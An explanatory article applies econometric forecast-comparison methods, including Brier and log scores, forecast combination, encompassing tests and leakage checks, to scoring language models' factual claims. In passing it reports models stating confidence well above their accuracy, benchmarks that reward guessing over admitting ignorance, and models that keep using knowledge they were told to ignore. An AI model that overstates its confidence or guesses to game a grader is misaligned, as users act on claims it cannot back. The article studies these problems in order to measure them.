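# Scoring language models' factual claims with econometric forecast-comparison tools

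## What do econometricians do when they compare forecasts?

Econometrics is the branch of economics that applies statistics to economic data, and forecasting is one of its main uses. People who rely on forecasts usually have more than one forecast of the same thing. For example, a survey of economists may put next year's inflation at one figure while bond prices imply another. Since the 1960s, econometricians have developed tools for measuring how wrong each forecast was, testing whether one forecaster really does better than another, and combining several forecasts into one.

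Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, present a similar problem. They make many factual claims, some of which are false, and three models may give three different answers to the same question. It is natural to try the econometric tools on them. How well the tools work for this purpose depends on details that require some vocabulary to explain.

### Forecasts, errors and losses

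A *claim* is a true-or-false statement by a model that someone can check. A *forecast* is the probability the model attaches to a claim before the scorer learns whether the claim is true. The claim need not be about the future, so a model can put 90% on a statement about the seventeenth century. The *outcome* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In practice the scorer works from a *label*, the verdict that a person or program has recorded, which can be wrong.

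The *forecast error* is the outcome minus the forecast. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a true claim has an error of +0.1, and one that assigns 0.7 to a false claim has an error of −0.7. A *loss function* turns the forecast and the outcome into a score, with lower being better. The most common loss function for yes-or-no events is the *Brier score*, which is the squared error. The table shows scores for two fictional models on five claims.

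| Claim | Outcome | A: forecast | A: error | A: squared | B: forecast | B: error | B: squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| Gold has atomic number 79 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.16 |
| The Peace of Westphalia dates from 1658 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.49 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| The Bank of England dates from 1694 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.16 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
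| The Danube flows into the Adriatic | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| **Mean** | | | | **0.142** | | | **0.132** |

Both models score better than the 0.25 that a model would get by answering 0.5 every time. More than half of each model's total loss comes from one claim, which gives the wrong date for the Peace of Westphalia (the correct date is 1648). Because the loss squares each error, one confident mistake outweighs several small errors.

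The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. His example was ten forecasts of rain, which he scored at 0.19. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are twice those used here. On the scale used here, the ten forecasts score 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who knew only that frequency could have said 30% each time and scored 0.21 on the same scale. The gap between 0.095 and 0.21 is a better guide to skill than either number alone.

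### Four questions about rival forecasts

Econometricians use a record like the one in the table to assess how serious the errors are, whether one forecaster is better than the other, whether the second adds any information to the first, and how to combine their forecasts.

How much harm a forecast error does depends on how people use the forecast. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, retells an example Granger gave in 1969. A bank must decide how large a computer to buy for its current accounts. If it overestimates its future business, it wastes money on the machine, and if it underestimates, the machine cannot handle the accounts. These mistakes need not be equally harmful, but squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Likewise, accepting a false claim about a drug dose may do far more harm than doubting a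 true one. The choice of loss function therefore depends partly on the intended use, though some loss functions, called *proper scoring rules*, also reward honest probabilities. The Brier score is one of these.

The table does not settle the second question. B has the lower mean, but A did better on three of the five claims, and a sixth could easily erase B's lead of 0.01. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, illustrates the problem with two imagined records for US inflation, a survey of professional forecasters with a mean squared error of 1.80 and a forecast from inflation-indexed bonds with 1.92. One of the two had to come out ahead in any given sample, so the survey may be better or may only have been lucky. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, supplied what is now the standard test. It takes the *loss differential*, the loss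 of one forecaster minus the loss of the other on the same item, and checks whether its average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The test works with almost any loss function and, as Diebold stresses, requires no knowledge of how the forecasters arrived at their figures, which makes it attractive for language models whose makers keep the details secret.

Econometricians use encompassing tests to check whether a user who has the better forecast can ignore the other. The Economics Network's teaching guide, *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison*, distinguishes these tests from accuracy statistics, which only rank forecasts. One forecast *encompasses* another when adding the other to it cannot reduce the expected loss. Chong and Hendry (1986) proposed the first test under this name in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*. They had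 in mind large models of whole economies, which outsiders could hardly examine piece by piece, and their test needs only the models' forecasts. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, point out that encompassing is formally the same as an older idea, the "conditional efficiency" of Charles Nelson (1972) and of Granger and Paul Newbold (1973). Clements and Harvey also worked out the tests for probability forecasts, such as the probability of a recession, and true-or-false claims require this form of the tests.

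Combination has the longest history of the four. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the combining of estimates back to the mathematician Laplace in 1818. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, begin with Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably accurate. The econometric work began with a 1963 comparison by a researcher named Barnard, which Granger (2001) recalls in *Combining Forecasts*, a reprinted review. Barnard found the newer of two forecasting methods superior, but a simple average of the two beat both. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, then asked whether a weighted average would do better still, and showed how to set the weights from past errors. They objected to keeping only the better forecast because the discarded one nearly always holds some useful independent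 information.

In one of their examples, which Clements reworks, two simple trend models forecast the output of the British gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965. The sum of squared errors was 84.4 for the better model and 263.3 for the worse, yet a combination that gave the worse model a weight of 0.16 reduced the sum to 78.8. The better model tended to forecast too high and the worse one too low, so their errors partly offset each other. However, the weight was chosen with hindsight, using the full record. Correcting the better model for its past bias also gave a lower sum than the combination, 77.0, so adding the second model in effect corrected a bias that the user could have corrected without it.

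Econometricians developed these methods in the reverse of their logical order. They were combining forecasts in 1969 and testing for redundancy in 1986, but they didn't have a general test of whether one forecast was better than another until 1995. According to Diebold, *Econometrica* rejected the paper that introduced this test with a quarter-page report expressing bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject.

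### Error correlation

For the five claims in the table, averaging A's and B's forecasts gives a mean Brier score of 0.1265. This is better than either model's score, but only about 4% better than B's. The gain over B is small because A and B err in the same direction on every claim, too low on the true ones and too high on the false ones. The correlation between their errors is about 0.85.

For two unbiased and equally accurate forecasts the effect has a simple formula. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors. If each has an expected squared error of σ², and ρ is the correlation between them, the expected squared error of the average is

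(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ² (1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts halves the squared error if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). The reduction falls to a quarter at ρ = 0.5 and to zero at ρ = 1. According to Clements, no other weighting of two such forecasts does better.

Models often give answers without probabilities, and the natural way to score them is then to count right and wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 4 questions (20% of 20). The table shows a case where their mistakes are not independent, with the numbers expected under independence in brackets.

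| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 72 (64) | 8 (16) | 80 |
| **A wrong** | 8 (16) | 12 (4) | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both models are wrong on 12 questions, 8 more than we would expect if their errors were independent. The largest possible excess is 16, which would occur if they failed on exactly the same 20 questions. Their *error correlation* is therefore 8/16, or 0.5. It measures how much two models err on the same claims, beyond what their error rates imply.

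Someone who uses B to check A will catch 8 of A's 20 mistakes, compared with 16 if the models' errors were independent. Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct. They agree on 84 questions and are wrong on 12 of those, or one in seven. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68 and be wrong on 4, or one in seventeen. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a ranking by accuracy alone would not show this difference.

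The count doesn't show why the errors coincide. Some questions are hard, so even two experts working separately would tend to miss the same ones. Forecasters also resemble each other. Wang and colleagues note that they draw on overlapping information and use similar methods, so their forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, even though that would be preferable.

### How language models differ from the older forecasters

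Econometricians developed these tools for surveys, markets and statistical models. Language models depart from that setting in at least three ways.

Many of a language model's claims are about the past, so the model may have read the answer in training, whereas nobody can look up the answer to an inflation forecast when it is made. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, express the resulting requirement in econometric terms as "no training leakage". Roughly, a model's average loss on a test set is a fair guide to its loss on other cases only if the test items were no more likely than those cases to be in its training data, or if having seen them makes no difference to its performance. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first half of each description of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. It completed 344 of them word for word, and still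 completed 330 when told to disregard anything after the bill's date. These counts probably understate the leakage, since a model can benefit from a text that it cannot recite.

A model that recalls an outcome from its training data appears to have predicted it. Recall is less clearly a problem for settled facts, because users want a model to remember what it has read. But the score is still misleading if the test questions and their answers were more common in the training data than the things people will later ask about. Both problems are called *contamination*.

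A second difference is that the models share much of their training data. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind today's models, 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. Some of that correlation does not reflect shared mistakes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcome enters both errors. Surprising events also push all sensible forecasters off in the same direction. Still, the Metaculus community scored 0.084 on these questions while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, which suggests a good part of the models' error was avoidable.

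*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this difficulty by examining which wrong answers models choose. Its data include one collection of 349 models and another of 71. Pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong, and more so when they had the same developer or architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, which is a problem for building a panel from the best models available. Neither study isolates shared training data as the cause, and Spiro lists similar architectures and similar fine-tuning on human feedback as other possible causes.

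The third difference is that one answer can contain many related claims. A chatbot's short biography of a scientist may contain thirty checkable claims, and if the model has confused two people with the same name, a dozen of them can be false for that one reason. Counting these as twelve separate failures overstates how much the scorer has learned. Errors in economic forecasts for successive months also tend to be correlated, and Diebold and Mariano's test allows for this. But claims within an answer aren't regularly spaced in time, and their number may vary from two in one answer to fifty in the next.

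Direct measurements of how errors are related within a single answer are hard to find. The closest is Ali (2026), *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, which looked for groups of benchmark questions that one model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such groups when the model's answers came from independent draws, but did detect them when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in the model's choice of words) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Claims within a single answer have far more in common than a seed, because the model writes each sentence based on the ones before it, so their errors are probably more closely related than errors across separate questions.

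## When can a model's assertion be scored as a forecast?

The econometric tools apply to a chatbot's answer only after someone turns the text into claims with probabilities. The resulting scores are meaningful only if four conditions hold. Each claim must be definitely true or false. The model must attach a probability to it. The model must not have had access to the outcome, a condition that has to be interpreted differently when the claim is about a settled fact. Finally, the claims being checked must be a fair sample of those the system makes in use.

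### Splitting an answer into claims

Researchers who check long answers usually split them into *atomic claims*, statements that each contain one checkable fact. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes two complementary operations. Decomposition cuts a sentence into parts, and decontextualization adds whatever each part needs to stand alone, such as the name behind a "she". Consider this invented paragraph:

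> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won it again in 1911, which made her the first person to win the physics prize twice. Many colleagues admired her, and her work in the First World War was important.

| | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curie grew up in Warsaw | true |
| 2 | Curie moved to Paris in 1891 | true |
| 3 | Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | true |
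| 4 | Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 | false |
| 5 | Curie was the first person to win the physics prize twice | false |
| 6 | Many colleagues admired Curie | unclear |
| 7 | Curie's work in the First World War was important | none |

Claims 4 and 5 reflect the same mistake. Curie's 1911 prize was for chemistry, and the first person to win the physics prize twice was John Bardeen, in 1972. If the model gives each of the five checkable claims a probability of 0.9, its mean Brier score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.33. Splitting the same text differently changes the score, even though the model's confidence stays the same. Merging claims 4 and 5 would give 0.21. Dividing claim 4 into "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911", which is true, and "Curie's 1911 prize was for physics", which is false, would give 0.28.

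Splitting also discards the dependence between claims. Treating claims 4 and 5 as independent gives a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance that both are true. But claim 5 is very unlikely to be true unless claim 4 is, so the chance is close to 0.9. Decontextualization can change whether a claim is true. The "it" in "won it again" could mean the physics prize or any Nobel Prize, and claim 4 is true only on the second reading.

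The last two claims are too vague to label with confidence. *TriQua* (2026) has the splitter treat a reported opinion as a fact about the opinion, which would help with claim 6 if it were clear how many colleagues count as "many". Claim 7 would be checkable if the paragraph mentioned Curie's mobile X-ray units. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating all text as verifiable can penalize models unfairly, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the splitter return "No verifiable claim". But if vague claims are dropped, a model can improve its score by being vague, so a scorer should report how many were dropped.

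The source used to check a model's claims can leave a substantial number unresolved. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims, and 12 could not be confirmed or refuted from the subjects' Wikipedia articles. People who write questions for models face the same problem. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, removed prediction-market questions such as whether a cast-iron pan makes steak better.

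### Probabilities for settled facts

A model can give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648, even though the date is fixed, because the probability describes the model's information, which may not be enough to settle the date. A scorer can check whether the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 0.7 are true, whether they concern old treaties or next year's elections. Two calibrated models can still give the same claim different probabilities because one has better information.

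ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, included 50 multiple-choice questions that have fixed answers but that a model has almost no way of answering, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. With four options and no information, the right probability is 0.25. Its expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, whereas a model that guesses and states 100% scores 0.75 on average. The better models did say 25%, and then guessed right more often than one time in four, presumably because some options were more plausible than others.

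A low probability can also reflect a badly worded question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to ambiguous input, and notes that standard calibration measures treat them alike. If a model assigns 50% because a question has two readings, the scorer should fix the wording before scoring the answer.

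### Ways to get a probability from a model

A scorer can ask the model for a probability, compute one from its internal probabilities, repeat the question and count how often the answers agree, or treat a plain statement as a forecast of 100%.

You can ask any chatbot how confident it is, but the confidence it states tends to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025, stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. Newer models still differ widely in calibration. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the same test. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test of 15 models, Brier scores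 ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating their true chance of being right.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between forecasts and results. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra stated how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean forecast was 0.617, but it resolved 10.3% of them, and its Brier score was 0.351. A constant forecast of 0.617 would have scored 0.357, so varying its forecasts barely improved its score. A constant forecast equal to the share it resolved, 0.103, would have scored 0.092.

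A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and its internal probabilities come from the probability it gives each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Both figures depend on the wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" get different values although they are the same answer.

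The figure also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the preceding prompt, using five small open models on four question sets. The mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The chance that a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one rose from 0.57 to 0.76; the equivalent figure for stated confidence was 0.70. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed which of the two measures was better calibrated. A finding that one measure beats the other therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt.

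*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the share of agreeing answers to be well calibrated in base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants. Suppose such a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could predict text better by giving the answer less often, and training should already have made such a simple improvement. The argument requires that the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing, which is less plausible when it reasons at length first. In the paper's experiments, base models giving short answers were well calibrated, but both further training as an assistant and step-by-step reasoning broke the calibration.

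Chatbots have had that further training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 answers that 53 people collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but the example shows that a model can be consistent without being reliable.

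The remaining method is to treat a bare assertion as a probability of 1. The Brier score then equals the share of false claims. For the models Michael and colleagues tested, which got 79% of answers right, the score would be 0.21. Assigning every answer a probability of 0.79 would lower it to 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166. Treating assertions as certain is reasonable if users see no hedge and act on what they read, but it assigns a probability that the model did not output. A scorer with a long enough record can instead use the model's past accuracy on similar claims.

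Meyer and colleagues compared three of the methods on the same 99 trivia questions. The table gives Brier scores. The last row is calculated from the models' error counts, nine for DeepSeek Flash and eight for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Source of the probability | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated together with the answer | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Stated in a separate call, for the fixed answer | 0.132 | 0.061 |
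| Share of three further answers that agree | 0.057 | 0.148 |
| Bare assertion, read as 1 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Both models scored best when they stated the probability together with the answer. Two of the other scores were worse than treating every answer as certain. One of these was Claude's agreement score, perhaps partly because the matching rule counted some differently worded answers as disagreements. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few errors. Rewording the request for a probability also moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. The score therefore depends on the prompt and method as well as the model, and the scorer should fix the prompt and method before seeing any labels.

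Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Memory and leakage

The claim that Alphabet's share price reached $190 by December 2024 is a fair test of a model's factual knowledge, even if the model read about the outcome in training. But the claim is worthless as a forecast dated July 2024 if the model has read about the outcome, because a real forecaster could not have done so in July.

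As a general rule, a model may use any information it will have when deployed. For settled facts, that includes its memory, and its search tool if users will have one. The model may not have special access to the test, such as a published answer key in its training data, which is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept their questions private. For future events, it may not use anything that appeared after the date of the forecast.

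The cleanest way to test a model on outcomes that aren't in its training data is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait. That is slow, so most researchers *backtest*, which means asking about past events as if they were still to come. They can restrict the test to events after the model's *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends, or they can instruct the model not to use information about the outcome.

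Douven's study shows how much the choice of events can matter. The study, which was mainly about combined forecasts, tested 15 models without search on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Ten were "cloud" models, which run on their developers' servers, and five were smaller "local" models, which run on a user's own computer. The first 208 questions resolved between June 2024 and March 2026, so many of the answers were in some models' training data. A clean set of 94 questions, 46 of them new, resolved after every model's cutoff.

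| Brier score of the average forecast | Cloud models | Local models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 208 questions | 0.254 | 0.345 | 35.8% |
| 94 clean questions | 0.312 | 0.340 | 8.9% |

The local models scored about the same on both sets, while the cloud models got much worse on the clean one. This suggests that the clean questions weren't simply harder, although the local models are so weak that their scores would barely change with difficulty. Douven also checked the 48 clean questions among the original 208 and found a gap of 13.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of those that resolved later.

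The ranking of the models changed as well. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.53 (1 would mean the same order). Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this is probably noise, since Douven considers 94 questions too few for a stable ranking. Both groups' average scores on the clean questions were also worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The clean set therefore shows that neither group could forecast these questions well without search, but it is weaker evidence about which group is better.

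Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found much less contamination. They gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and compared events resolved by the end of 2024 with events resolved from 30 June 2025. The four Claude models scored 0.196 to 0.220 on the earlier events and 0.183 to 0.192 on the later ones, so they did slightly better where they should have had less to remember. However, the study lists training cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four, so those models may have seen some of the later outcomes. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has a cutoff of March 2025 and also improved, from 0.211 to 0.183.

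The two results can both be right if models remember prominent events and forget obscure ones. Li and colleagues' data weakly support this explanation. For all four Claude models, heavily traded markets were slightly easier than thinly traded ones before the dividing line and slightly harder after it. Douven used only questions with at least 75 traders. A contamination estimate from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to contamination in another.

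### Can a model ignore what it knows?

Economists often backtest by telling the model to use no information from after a given date. In an experiment with congressional bills, Ludwig and colleagues showed that GPT-4o could still recite texts it had been told to disregard. *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper by Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), presents a test of whether such an instruction affects forecasts.

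One of their prompts gives the date as 15 May 2005, supplies the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. It forbids the use of any knowledge from after May 2002. For the first test, they repeat the prompt with the same statistics and the same 2002 limit, but change the stated date to one well after the model's release. A model that obeys the limit has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the model is probably drawing on what it knows about 2005 and 2006. This inference assumes that the date is irrelevant to an obedient forecaster, and someone could reasonably object that the economy of the 2030s may not behave like that of 2005.

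The second test moves the limit up to the date of the original forecast to detect a subtler problem called *context bias*. Even a model that doesn't reproduce the outcome has a great deal of information about the policies and debates of 2005, and it will have no such background for a date after its release. Its past accuracy would therefore overstate its future accuracy. A difference in this test points to context bias only if the model has passed the first test. None of the tested models passed either test.

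*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) offers the explanation that models can't reliably identify when they learned something. Its remedy is to split the model's reasoning into atomic claims, date each one, and have the model answer again without those that are too recent. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead measures a model's recall of the period in question. In its financial data, the link between recall and forecasts disappeared after Llama-3.3-70B's training cutoff, which supports using the cutoff as a dividing line.

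### Leaks through search

A model can't have memorized the answer to a question about events after its training data ends, but it may still find the answer if it can search the web. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news before it answers. In backtests, they told the search provider to return nothing published after the forecast date. When they asked about a company's shares with a limit of July 2024, the results included the price from July 2025 because the page had a live price display. Wikipedia articles also leaked later information, because the provider returned their current versions.

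A language model judged 4,411 search responses for leaks and flagged 236. A manual check covered 502 cases, including 81 that the model had flagged. Of those 81, 16 were real leaks, and the check found 9 others that the model had missed. Based on these rates, the estimated share of all search results that leaked was about 1.65%.

That estimate may be too low. The judge flagged 16% of the hand-checked cases but only 5% of all responses, so flagged cases seem to be over-represented in the check. Of the 421 unflagged cases in the check, 9 were leaks. The same rate across all 4,175 unflagged responses would mean about 89 missed leaks instead of the report's 26, and a total leak rate of about 3%.

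Leaks appear to have had little effect on the score under either check. Removing every flagged response raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and setting the forecast to 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. These checks can't account for leaks that the judge missed, but the system also did well on 64 live markets, where no leak was possible, scoring 0.100 against 0.111 for the market price.

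The low leak rate doesn't carry over to other models. When Alur and colleagues ran their system with OpenAI's open model OSS-120b, it appeared to get the best score of any model they had tried, 0.1076. They then found that 17% of its news queries leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. Each model therefore needs its own leak audit, especially if its score is unexpectedly good.

Even a perfect date filter would leave some leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. The search returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which is relevant only because of what happened at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The choice of questions can also leak information about outcomes. If someone writes backtest questions from later news reports, few will be about companies that have shut down, so a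 question about a company suggests that the company survived.

### A fair sample of claims

A backtest that leaves out questions about failed companies also differs from real use, because people would have asked about those companies. Tests on settled facts likewise differ from real use, because benchmark questions are often harder than the ones users ask. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones, so whether a test finds overconfidence or underconfidence can depend on its mix of questions.

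Suppose a model assigns 88% confidence to every claim, and is right on 95% of easy claims and 60% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 77.5% of the time and looks overconfident by 10.5 points. If 90% of its claims in actual use are easy, it is right 91.5% of the time and is underconfident by 3.5 points. Scores also vary by topic. In Li and colleagues' later group of events, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, a far larger difference than any between the Claude models' overall scores.

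The most direct remedy is to draw answers at random from real use and check the claims in them. The scorer then has to decide whether to give equal weight to each claim or to each answer. If one answer contains 2 claims, both true, and another contains 50, of which 10 are false, the error rate is 19% with claims weighted equally but 10% with answers weighted equally.

The sample should also keep the claims for which the model gave no usable probability. Li and colleagues left out roughly a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts because they couldn't extract a number from the replies. If those questions were harder than the rest, the model's score makes it look more accurate than it is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead scored each refusal or unreadable reply as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would have favoured the models that refuse hard questions most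 often.

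## Which loss function should a false claim be scored by?

Most factual benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so an unsure model loses nothing by guessing, and a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, used a rubric under which such an admission could still score below a fair answer that contained a false claim.

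### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). To give answering a positive expected score only above a chosen confidence *t*, the scorer sets *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The table shows the penalty for several thresholds and the expected score from answering.

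| Threshold *t* | Penalty | 60% sure | 95% sure | 99.5% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −39.00 | −4.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties like these are old. Several national exams have used them, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to the way AI researchers use them. The first is to state the threshold and the penalty in the question itself. If the threshold is secret, a cautious model wins when it happens to be high and a bold one wins when it happens to be low, so the ranking partly reflects luck. If it is stated, one model can be best at every threshold, and a scorer can ask the same questions at several thresholds to check whether the model becomes more selective as it should. (Their own list of examples contains a slip: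 it pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

The second change is to put the penalties into the mainstream benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialized tests of false claims won't help much if every other test still rewards guessing. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from the way benchmarks are graded. They also trace some false claims to an earlier stage of training, in which models learn to imitate text and have too little data on rare facts.

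### Proper scoring rules

A model that abstains when its confidence is below 0.9 may have 85% confidence in its best answer or almost none. If the model states a probability instead, the scorer can tell these cases apart, but only if misstating that probability does not lower the model's expected loss.

A *proper scoring rule* is a loss function whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states its true probability. The proof that the Brier score is one takes a line of algebra. If a claim is true with probability *q* and the model states *p*, the expected squared error is

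*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the stated probability, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*, so stating any other probability raises the expected loss.

Some reasonable-looking alternatives fail this test, including absolute error, which is the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. If a model is 70% sure of a claim, its expected loss is 0.42 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%, so it minimizes its expected loss by exaggerating its confidence.

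The main alternative to the Brier score is the *log score*, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors very differently. The table shows the loss on a false claim.

| Probability given to the false claim | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
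| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Moving from 90% to 99% confidence in a false claim raises the Brier score by about a fifth and doubles the log score. The Brier score hardly changes beyond 99%. The log score is therefore more useful for distinguishing a model that is wrong once in a hundred times from one that is wrong once in ten thousand.

Under the log score, a single false claim makes a chatbot's average loss infinite if the scorer treats a bare assertion as a forecast of 100%. Capping the forecasts avoids this, but the cap then largely determines the result. Each false assertion receives a loss of 6.9 with a cap of 0.999 and 13.8 with a cap of 0.999999. A grader who mistakenly marks a true claim as false can also create a huge loss for a model that was rightly confident. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a small model for quick choices between options, gives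 a related reason for using the Brier score in training, which is that it limits how much rare confident errors can dominate the score.

### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score mixes several things that a user may want to know separately. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. The scorer groups the claims by the probability that the model stated and then calculates:

- *calibration*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims in the group that were true;
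- *resolution*, the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share;
- *base uncertainty*, the overall share of true claims multiplied by the overall share of false ones.

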